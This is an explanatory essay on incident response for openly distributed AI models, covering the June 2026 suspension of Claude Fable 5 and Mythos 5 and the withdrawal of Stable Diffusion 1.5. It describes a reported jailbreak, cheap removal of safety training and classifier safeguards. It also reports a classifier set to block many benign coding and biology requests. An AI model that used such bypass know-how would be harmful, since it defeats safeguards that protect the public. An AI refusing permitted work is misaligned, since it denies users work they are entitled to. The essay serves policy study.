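# Incident response for openly distributed AI systems

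## What changes when people can download an AI system

Most people who use artificial intelligence use hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They can reach these models only through servers that the provider controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware and others run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

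People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. In *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert reserves the term for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. When something goes wrong, though, the weights matter most, because anyone who has them can run the model and change it.

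A model on its own produces text, images or other output. An agent is software that uses a model to take actions, such as posting, writing code or sending messages. A self-hosted agent runs on a machine that its user controls, and its model may run on that machine or on a company's servers. If the model is on a company's servers, the company can cut off the agent's access to it, but the user still has the agent software and can connect it to a different model. An operator is the person or organisation that runs a particular agent or copy of a model.

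An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. Incident response means detecting the incident, stopping the harm, correcting its cause and repairing the damage. Stopping the harm and correcting its cause are separate jobs. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the example of a user who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Closing the user's account may contain the incident, unless the user has already shared the design. The provider still has to fix the model so that other users cannot do the same, which can take a lot of experimentation and testing.

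Withdrawing a model ends further supply but leaves existing copies in place. Recalling a model means returning or disabling the copies that users already have, though statutes sometimes define "recall" differently. Car makers and food companies routinely recall products, but nobody has a dependable way to recall model weights.

### The five deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote their framework at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They took its outline from cybersecurity, where response teams prepare for incidents, monitor for them, act, and then recover and learn. For the action stage, they propose five categories of "deployment corrections": restrictions on users, access frequency, capabilities, and uses, as well as shutdown. A provider can combine these corrections and set some of them to trigger automatically.

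All five corrections depend on the provider's control of the server. A request to a hosted model arrives there under a customer's account. The server can check the account, count the request against a limit, screen the text, pass it to the model, and screen the answer before sending it back. The provider can intervene at any of these points, and a change takes effect for every user. With a downloaded model, the operator runs the model on their own hardware, so requests never pass through the provider. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues excluded open-source models from their framework, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" on them. An explainer in Tech Policy Press (2024) describes the ability to use the tools on such models as "minimal or non-existent". This is roughly accurate for a developer acting alone, but the corrections fail for different reasons, and others can still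 use parts of some of them.

A provider that hosts a model can put offending accounts or network addresses on a blocklist. If it cannot identify the offenders, it can serve only an allowlist of customers it has vetted. The Tech Policy Press explainer applies these two steps, in that order, to a cyberattack. Both can fail even on a hosted model. People who use an application built on the model are harder to identify than the customer who pays for it, and in one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company abandons its allowlist because attackers could break into the approved accounts. The developer of a downloaded model has no accounts to close and may never learn that a given copy exists. According to NTIA's *Public Safety*, a 2024 analysis by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, it is hard to monitor whether someone has removed the safeguards from open weights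 unless that person uploads the altered model publicly.

A provider can limit how often its model is used by counting the prompts an account sends in an hour, or the calls the model makes to other software, and refusing any above a cap. In another scenario from *Deployment corrections*, a company raises its hourly cap, and agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical. Journalists then discover that people are using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, and spends several months identifying the culprits before raising it again. With a downloaded model, the only cap is the capacity of the operator's hardware, and an operator who wants more output can buy or rent more machines. Hardware is still a real constraint for a large model, and if the operator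 rents, the company that owns the machines can also meter and limit their use.

Some restrictions on a model's capabilities are part of the provider's service and are not included when people download the weights. For example, a provider can screen answers for malware or viral genome sequences, reduce how much text the model can process at once, reset long sessions, or stop customers from training the model further. Operators who run downloaded models can install their own filters, but they can also remove them.

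Other restrictions change the model itself. The provider of a hosted model trains it to refuse certain requests, or tries to erase a dangerous skill, and then replaces the old weights, so customers get the corrected version without doing anything. The publisher of an open-weight model can do the same training and post the result, but operators have to download it themselves. The old file still works, and operators who were misusing it have the most reason to keep it.

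Safety training built into the original weights does not hold well either. NTIA cites a 2023 experiment in which Gade and colleagues removed it from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving the model's performance. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own purposes, and standard tests often missed the loss. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists weights that resist harmful modification as an unsolved problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats tamper resistance as a goal, and adds that researchers lack a rigorous way to estimate how badly a model could behave after realistic tampering.

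Restrictions on use are mostly a matter of contract. A provider forbids certain high-stakes applications in its usage policy, checks who its customers are, and closes the accounts of those who break the rules. It can also set technical limits, such as denying the model a web browser, or offer a narrower version that does one job. The publisher of open weights can put the same prohibitions in a licence, but it can't check who the users are or close their accounts. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work anyway, which Özcan and colleagues cite as an example of how little such terms can enforce. A licence probably still restrains a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, so open release weakens this correction, whereas it removes some others entirely. But the people a response most needs to reach are the least likely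 to care about the licence. The operator also controls the technical limits, as it does the filters, because it decides which tools to connect.

The remaining option is shutdown, in which a provider can take the model off the market, cut the power to the machines that run it, destroy the weights, or bar a relaunch until independent reviewers approve one. Shutdown can be quick. O'Brien and colleagues report that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026 after a US export directive. Tay and Galactica were easy cases in one respect, because hardly anyone had built on them yet. Shutting down a model that other services depend on can break those services,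 and in some industries could lead to deaths. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want providers to arrange fallbacks in advance, and Reuel and colleagues list this disruption among the technical problems that still need work.

The publisher of an open-weight model can withdraw it but cannot retrieve the copies people already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled", and NTIA and Özcan and colleagues agree. Users also compress a model, train it further or otherwise alter it, and each result is a derivative with its own file and often its own name. Even a complete list of everyone who downloaded the original would miss the people who have only a derivative. Theft or a leak can also make a hosted model downloadable without the developer's consent, which is why O'Brien and colleagues put the security of weights alongside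 the decision not to publish them.

### Who can still act

With a hosted model, one company fills most of the roles in a response. It made the model, distributes access, runs or rents the machines, and keeps the logs. Publishing the weights splits these roles among parties who may have no contract with each other and may not know about each other. Özcan and colleagues sort the actors in this field into three groups: builders and enablers, evaluators and standard-setters, and implementers and enforcers. This grouping suits a discussion of policy but is too coarse for an emergency, because it puts a model's developer and the site that distributes it in the same group, although they control different things. The five parties that matter here are the publisher, the repository, the supplier of computing or of a hosted model, the operator, and the platform where the harm appears.

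The publisher usually knows the model best. It can withdraw the file, warn users, post a corrected version and attach new licence terms to later releases. But it cannot change or delete copies that people already hold.

A repository is a site from which people download models. *Beyond the Binary* reports that the largest, Hugging Face, carried more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. A repository can remove a model against the publisher's wishes, and it can remove derivatives that the original publisher had no part in making. But it can only remove files from its own site, and another site may carry the same file.

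Suppliers of computing have more power than the phrase "largely unenforceable" suggests, and the evidence is in an appendix to *Deployment corrections* itself. Most AI that runs at scale runs on cloud companies' clusters, because large models need a lot of memory and data centres provide it cheaply. A cloud company knows how much computing each customer uses because it bills them for it. It could check the identity of anyone who rents a great deal (the paper mentions more than 1,000 chips for three months), keep a line open to law enforcement, trace a harmful deployment to an account, and turn it off. *Deployment corrections* compares this with shutting down the server behind an illegal website whose owner is anonymous. The comparison is fair, but in both cases somebody first has to work out which server it is. A model small enough for a laptop doesn't need a supplier. But if a self-hosted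 agent depends on a hosted model, the company that supplies the model can use all five corrections against the agent.

Only the operator has full control of a particular copy, and can stop it immediately if they learn of a problem and want to act. But the operator may be the culprit, may be asleep, or may have forgotten that an agent is still running. The platform where the harm appears, such as a social network or a code-sharing site, can delete the post and close the account without knowing which model produced the material. However, the model keeps running, and its operator can open another account.

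Cases this different are hard to compare without asking the same questions about each. The four most useful questions are who noticed the incident, who could act, how long the response took, and what kept running afterwards.

The provider of a hosted model can notice problems by watching its traffic. In the last scenario in *Deployment corrections*, a model begins to give irrelevant answers between one and two in the morning. An automatic limit on bad responses cuts off most customers, and the security team diagnoses the problem by five and shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. The publisher of an open-weight model has no traffic to watch and normally hears about problems from outside. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges how hard monitoring is after an open release and steers developers towards safeguards and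 documentation beforehand.

Records of AI incidents have similar gaps. Reuel and colleagues observe that the main databases draw only on public sources, so they probably hold only a fraction of what happens, and that the entries lack details such as which model was involved and what safeguards it had. Incidents that nobody traced to a model, or that an operator quietly fixed, do not become known cases, so the known cases probably make detection look more reliable than it is.

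### How far open models trail closed ones

Downloadable models are a few months behind hosted ones. If they were years behind, the loss of the five corrections would be a smaller worry, because providers would meet each new danger first, on systems they could still change, and everyone else would have years to prepare. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The method takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights, reached it.

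The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which put it 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first model to reach that level. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Earlier releases show no steady trend in the lag at launch: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have had private models at these levels sooner, which would make the true lag longer.

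Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability, and Mozilla gets about 4.4 months from data on how long a task a model can complete. The lag is longer for hacking, one of the skills that worry people most. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the figure in its title, and Hedlin reports a July estimate of four to seven months from the UK's AI Security Institute. The size of the gap therefore depends on which skill is measured and how, and models with equal scores on a general index may not be equally able to do harm.

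Even the longer estimates are short compared with the time governments and large organisations need to make changes. If a provider finds that its hosted model has a dangerous skill, it can restrict that skill effectively on that model. But if the recent pattern holds, somebody may publish weights with a comparable skill within three to seven months, and no provider will be able to restrict those. O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this in 2023 and listed it among the reasons a company might hesitate to correct its own model, because the company would bear the cost and the danger would return from elsewhere. The correction is still worth making because it gives others months to repair the systems under threat.

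### What a restriction costs

Open weights also do a great deal of good, and any incident response that removes them loses some of those benefits. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) divides the benefits into transparency and oversight, research, wider adoption, and the spreading of benefits and power. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that they may outweigh the added risk of release. The practical advantages are easier to see than the economic ones. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute to the economy, and had to infer a benefit from research on open science and ordinary open-source software.

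One benefit of downloadable models is independent study. A university or charity that cannot afford to train a large model can examine how a published one works, and outside auditors can test a developer's safety claims without asking permission. NTIA considers access to weights necessary for most useful testing, but insufficient for the most thorough kind. Some of what researchers learn also applies to hosted models. For instance, a method for bypassing Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Claude, a finding that can help both defenders and attackers of those models.

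Local control is a second advantage. A hospital or a security team can run a model on its own machines without sending its records to another company. Users can also adapt the safeguards to their purpose. NTIA imagines an online therapy chatbot whose maker adds filters for harmful mental-health content that a general developer might not think of. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even without a signal. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

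Users of open weights do not depend on one supplier. The supplier of a hosted model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it without giving users a say, but an operator with a local copy can keep using that copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reducing single points of failure among the safety benefits of open weights. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code so that nobody abroad could cut off access to it.

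This independence from a supplier also prevents an effective recall. A provider cannot switch off an operator's copy, whether its reasons are good or bad. Acting late also affects users unevenly. The provider of a hosted model can keep serving hospitals and researchers from an allowlist while shutting everyone else out. Withdrawing a published model cannot be selective in this way. A researcher who needed the file next week loses access to it, while someone who downloaded it last month to cause harm still has it.

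## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for every customer in a single evening, after the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. Nobody can do this to an open-weight model, so the case shows what responders lose once the weights are public. But the speed was useful only if the models needed to be switched off, and that is still unclear.

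Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work under Project Glasswing.

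### From warning to shutdown

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found one, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The warnings came from outside Anthropic, even though it hosted the model and could watch its traffic.

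Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details. Anthropic left them running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm. In the letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any "foreign person", wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restriction.

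Anthropic announced the suspension on its status page at about 8:50 pm, according to the copy in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), but access did not end at once. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Willison (2026) reported still having access to Fable 5 at 9:01 pm. Willison then ran a script that sent the model "hi" about once a minute. The model replied to the 36th message just before 9:58 pm, but the next message, a minute later, returned an error recommending Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

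The cut-off came a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived. One log can only show when one account lost access, but Axios also puts the cut-off at about 10 pm. The technical work may have taken much less time, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other staff kept talking to officials after they learned that the export rules were coming. Counting from Amazon's call, the response took about a day, much of it spent trying to persuade Anthropic. The government could not shut the models off itself, so it could only put pressure on Anthropic to do so.

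### Why the order reached everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. It covered foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own employees. Blocking foreign network addresses would therefore not have been enough, since a French engineer working in California would still have had access. The order also took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

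Many requests don't come from a person logging in. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes companies that have built the models into internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents, which may pass on prompts from staff of any nationality. Anthropic could cut off every account, but it did not know enough about its users to cut off only the ones the order named. O'Brien and colleagues had identified this weakness in user restrictions.

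Anthropic could cut off every account because customers reached the models through central servers and never had the weights. Other companies also sold access, but they depended on Anthropic's permission and acted the same evening. Amazon's cloud business told customers at about 9:26 pm that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub also suspended Fable 5 across its Copilot coding products that day (GitHub, 2026).

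Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers are likely to have depended on it, and they could fall back on Opus 4.8. Even so, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. A shutdown a year after launch would probably have done far more damage.

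### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government made its case mostly through unnamed officials and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks describing the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Officials cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* claimed that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything.

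There may have been another motive. Citing one unnamed source, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It is unclear how they came to suspect this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it in their conversations.

Anthropic replied on the evening of the order that the jailbreak was narrow. It essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills.

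The company later tested this claim and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic names, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

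The public evidence favors Anthropic's technical argument. If Haiku 4.5 can do the same thing, removing Fable 5 does little to hinder an attacker, because Haiku 4.5 stayed online throughout. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only what was in Amazon's report. They could not establish whether a Chinese group had gained access, or whether the same jailbreak would have led to something worse. An official who cannot tell in an afternoon whether a jailbreak is serious has some reason to prefer a temporary shutdown, especially if the company seems dismissive.

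Anthropic also objected to how the government made its decision. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but says they should do so through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to privately tell a single company that it now needs an export licence.

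Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications receive. This procedure made the order quick but gave fewer people a chance to question it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

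Lawyers questioned whether the order was valid. Rozenshtein finds its legal basis plausible but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of American software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the technology is "released", and someone who prompts Fable 5 never sees its weights or code. The department might answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its replies. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on these grounds, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

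### Restoration and the new safeguards

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed off, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. This is the allowlist that O'Brien and colleagues describe, and it avoided the nationality problem because Anthropic only had to recognise approved organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers using it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds waited a little longer.

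Fable 5 already had classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers for signs of hacking. Anthropic's main change in the meantime was to train an improved one to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. The figure doesn't cover other techniques, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model resist all jailbreaks. When a classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead.

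The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign, so that an attacker who got past them would usually reach only harmless material. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the relaunch, some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions.

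The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, that finding is hard to reconcile with the urgency of 12 June. Kessler had named the same centre as the place where the department assesses such risks.

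The settlement covered much more than the jailbreak. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, but he kept the power to reimpose them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models.

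Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides were arguing mainly about the first two criteria. Amazon's finding would score low on the first by Anthropic's own tests, so governments may want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

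### Why the same order could not stop GLM-5.2

On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its paying subscribers. It promised to publish the weights the following week (Codersera, *GLM 5.2 Just Launched*, 2026) and did so on 16 June. The files total 1.51 terabytes, and their licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026). By 17 June, nine providers were offering the model through a single marketplace.

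GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's general index at the time, and ranked second to Fable 5 on a web development test. Two security evaluations found that it matched or approached leading American models at the kind of hacking that had prompted the ban, according to Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026). GLM-5.2 was probably less capable than Mythos 5, given the six-to-seven-month lag Barry later measured, so the ban may still have kept some capabilities out of reach.

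The Tech Times article concludes that no export order can reach GLM-5.2, for which there are two reasons. One is that Z.ai is a Chinese company, which an American official would struggle to command even if it had kept the weights private. The other is that the weights are public, which would limit the effect of an order to a company in any country. Until 16 June, Z.ai could have cut off all its subscribers, as Anthropic did. After that date, an order could have made Z.ai close its service and remove its files, but the nine providers could have kept serving their copies until each was ordered to stop. An operator with a copy on private hardware could have kept running it even then.

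Hardware limits how many such operators there are. Tom's Hardware notes that GLM-5.2 needs a cluster of business-grade chips or a workstation with a lot of memory, so most people will use it through a provider, and a government may be able to order a provider to stop offering it. The remaining operators would be those with the money and skill to run the model themselves, which could include the kind of state-backed group that officials said worried them.

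If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights at launch, Lutnick's letter three days later would not have affected anyone who had already downloaded them. They could also have ignored the new classifier, which every user of the hosted model got on 1 July. Whether US export rules apply to published weights is a separate legal question.

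## The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, an AI company in New York, withdrew its image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 29 August 2024, about eight months after researchers reported images of child sexual abuse in its training data. Two years later, the website Runway had removed it from still offered exact copies. Anthropic, by contrast, cut off every user of Fable 5 in one evening.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns a written description into a picture. Runway released it in 2022, and Stability AI, a London start-up, paid for the computing. The weights take up 4.27 gigabytes, and people can run the model or train it further at home.

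### How the Stanford study searched the training data

Developers train image generators on pictures with captions. Those used for Stable Diffusion came from LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.85 billion image addresses and captions that the non-profit LAION took from a public crawl of the web. The list contains no pictures, so anyone who trains on it has to download them from the addresses.

The first warnings came from outside LAION. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), someone reported a suspicious entry to the repository Hugging Face in August 2022. A LAION-5B engineer replied seven months later. The AI researcher Alex Champandard noticed that report, found another suspicious entry, and tipped off David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory.

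Thiel started work around September 2023. American researchers may not legally view child sexual abuse images, even to check for them, so the team had to search without viewing the pictures. As Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, they began with the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be sexually explicit. They sent those addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of each picture and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Matches went to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view them and could rule out false matches.

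The team then used the confirmed images to search the list for similar ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. To find uncatalogued abuse images, they ran a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn and sent its top results to the Canadian centre. They also compared exact fingerprints stored in LAION's list with a database from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

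*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published on 20 December, reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, 1,008 of which outside organisations had validated. About 30% of the web addresses the researchers checked no longer worked, so the developers of earlier models may have downloaded abuse images that the study missed.

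These counts are for the whole list, and Stable Diffusion used only part of it. According to the model card, a description that accompanies the weights and is reproduced in flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the first stage of training ran for 237,000 steps on the English-language part, with 2,048 pictures per step. That is about 485 million of roughly two billion pictures. LAION (2024) later matched 788 entries in the English part with Thiel's records of suspected images. If the developers drew pictures at random, well over a hundred of those 788 were probably used in the first stage alone.

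Thiel's report says that the presence of illegal pictures in the training data does not necessarily have a drastic influence on what a model can do, because the model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sex. Thiel told Hendrix that the developers had left both pictures of children and explicit adult pictures in the training data, which helped make the models capable of producing abuse images. Removing only the illegal pictures might therefore not have made the model safe. Repeated copies of one picture can also lead a model to reproduce the likeness of a particular victim.

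The report advised that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures should be "deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible".

### Eight months to a withdrawal

LAION took down its list on 19 December, the day before Stanford published, having just learned of the findings from the press. It later complained that Stanford should have warned it first. Advance warning is normal practice for security flaws, and it might have led LAION to take the list offline weeks earlier. But Thiel said that the person who brought the tip had already tried and failed to get anyone to act. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) also said that European privacy law required immediate deletion of the abuse data.

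Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed online, and on 29 December Thiel knew of no host that had removed a model, although "the majority of the harm is really in the models". Several companies could have acted, but most pointed to someone else or to a lack of evidence. Stability AI said that Runway had released version 1.5. *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024) reports that when Hugging Face was asked why it still hosted the model, a spokesperson described the site's safety tools and recommended a safer version. Civitai, a repository for image models that later banned models of real people, said it did not know what data the model had used, although the model card named the data. It said it would remove the model only on evidence of misuse.

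Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. The company called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself.

Outside pressure probably played some part. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still public. Runway did not reply to questions for the IEEE Spectrum article, which described the removal as "seemingly in response to our questions". Runway's explanation is plausible too, since the model was two years old and the company also retired its accompanying code.

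Runway's explanation affected what others did next. Its notice about unmaintained research code gave people a reason to preserve the model. If Runway had attributed the withdrawal to child abuse images, other hosts would have had a reason to check their own copies.

### What stayed online

Comfy Org, which makes software for running image models, keeps an archive of the model on Hugging Face, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, for "technical & accessibility reasons", such as testing old models. An account marked as Hugging Face staff proposed adding more files to this archive (*stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*). One employee's proposal is not company policy, but it suggests that not everyone at Hugging Face thought the model should be kept off the site.

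A separate mirror was online by 7 September 2024, nine days after the removal. When a user later got a "404" error from Runway's old page, the reply in aki0327's *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404* pointed to this mirror as having the same content. Runway's version had more than six million downloads in the month before it disappeared. The mirror had 3.77 million monthly downloads in April 2025, according to Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, and Hugging Face showed 2.36 million in November. Software often fetches models automatically, so there were probably far fewer users than downloads. The decline may be due more to the model's age than to its withdrawal.

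Civitai still offered the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the end of August 2024, along with hundreds of derivatives. Thiel had estimated that there were probably thousands of derivatives in all, many of them made to produce explicit images. Comfy Org's page lists 1,098 models made by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 further. Large organisations had also adapted the model for particular hardware and software, and Hugging Face still hosted Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5* in September 2025.

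New copies were still available in the summer of 2026. In July the site hosted user ZXC172's re-upload of Comfy Org's archive under the same title, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. In August it hosted slot-sloop's *frameyard-sd15-base*, an unchanged copy of the main file taken from the mirror.

Runway probably could not have used copyright to stop people from redistributing the model. The licence gives everyone an "irrevocable" right to reproduce and distribute it, as a commenter pointed out in julien-c's *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion from the time of release. Stability AI had asked the site to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request. During the discussion, one participant joked about typing the command that copies the whole repository.

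### Matching copies by their hashes

A file hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Hugging Face uses a method called SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Identical files always have the same code, and two different files practically never share one. Changing even one byte produces a completely different code.

Comfy Org's archive holds two versions of the model and describes one as "hash-identical" to Runway's upload. Other listings support this. The file in patrickvonplaten's *v1-5 / v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors*, a duplicate of Runway's repository, has a hash beginning 6ce01616. wyyadd's *sd-1.5 / v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors*, which comes from another user's copy of the archive, has the same 64-character hash. So does the file slot-sloop posted, and the page includes a command for checking it.

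The archive's other version stores each of the model's weights, of which there are a little over a billion, in 16 bits instead of the original's 32. This halves the file to 2.13 gigabytes and rounds the weights, so 0.1234567 becomes about 0.12347. The rounding is so slight that the model produces almost the same pictures, but it changes the bytes in the file and therefore the hash.

Changing the file format alone also produces a different hash, as with Jiali's *stable-diffusion-1.5 / v1-5-pruned-emaonly.ckpt*, which stores the weights in an older format without rounding them.

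| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Size | Hash begins | Same hash as Runway's file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of Runway's file (patrickvonplaten) | 4.27 GB | 6ce01616 | Yes |
| Copy online in August 2026 (slot-sloop) | 4.27 GB | 6ce01616 | Yes |
| Older file format (Jiali) | 4.27 GB | cc6cb271 | No |
| A 16-bit version (Hugging Face) | 2.13 GB | 75c7e003 | No |

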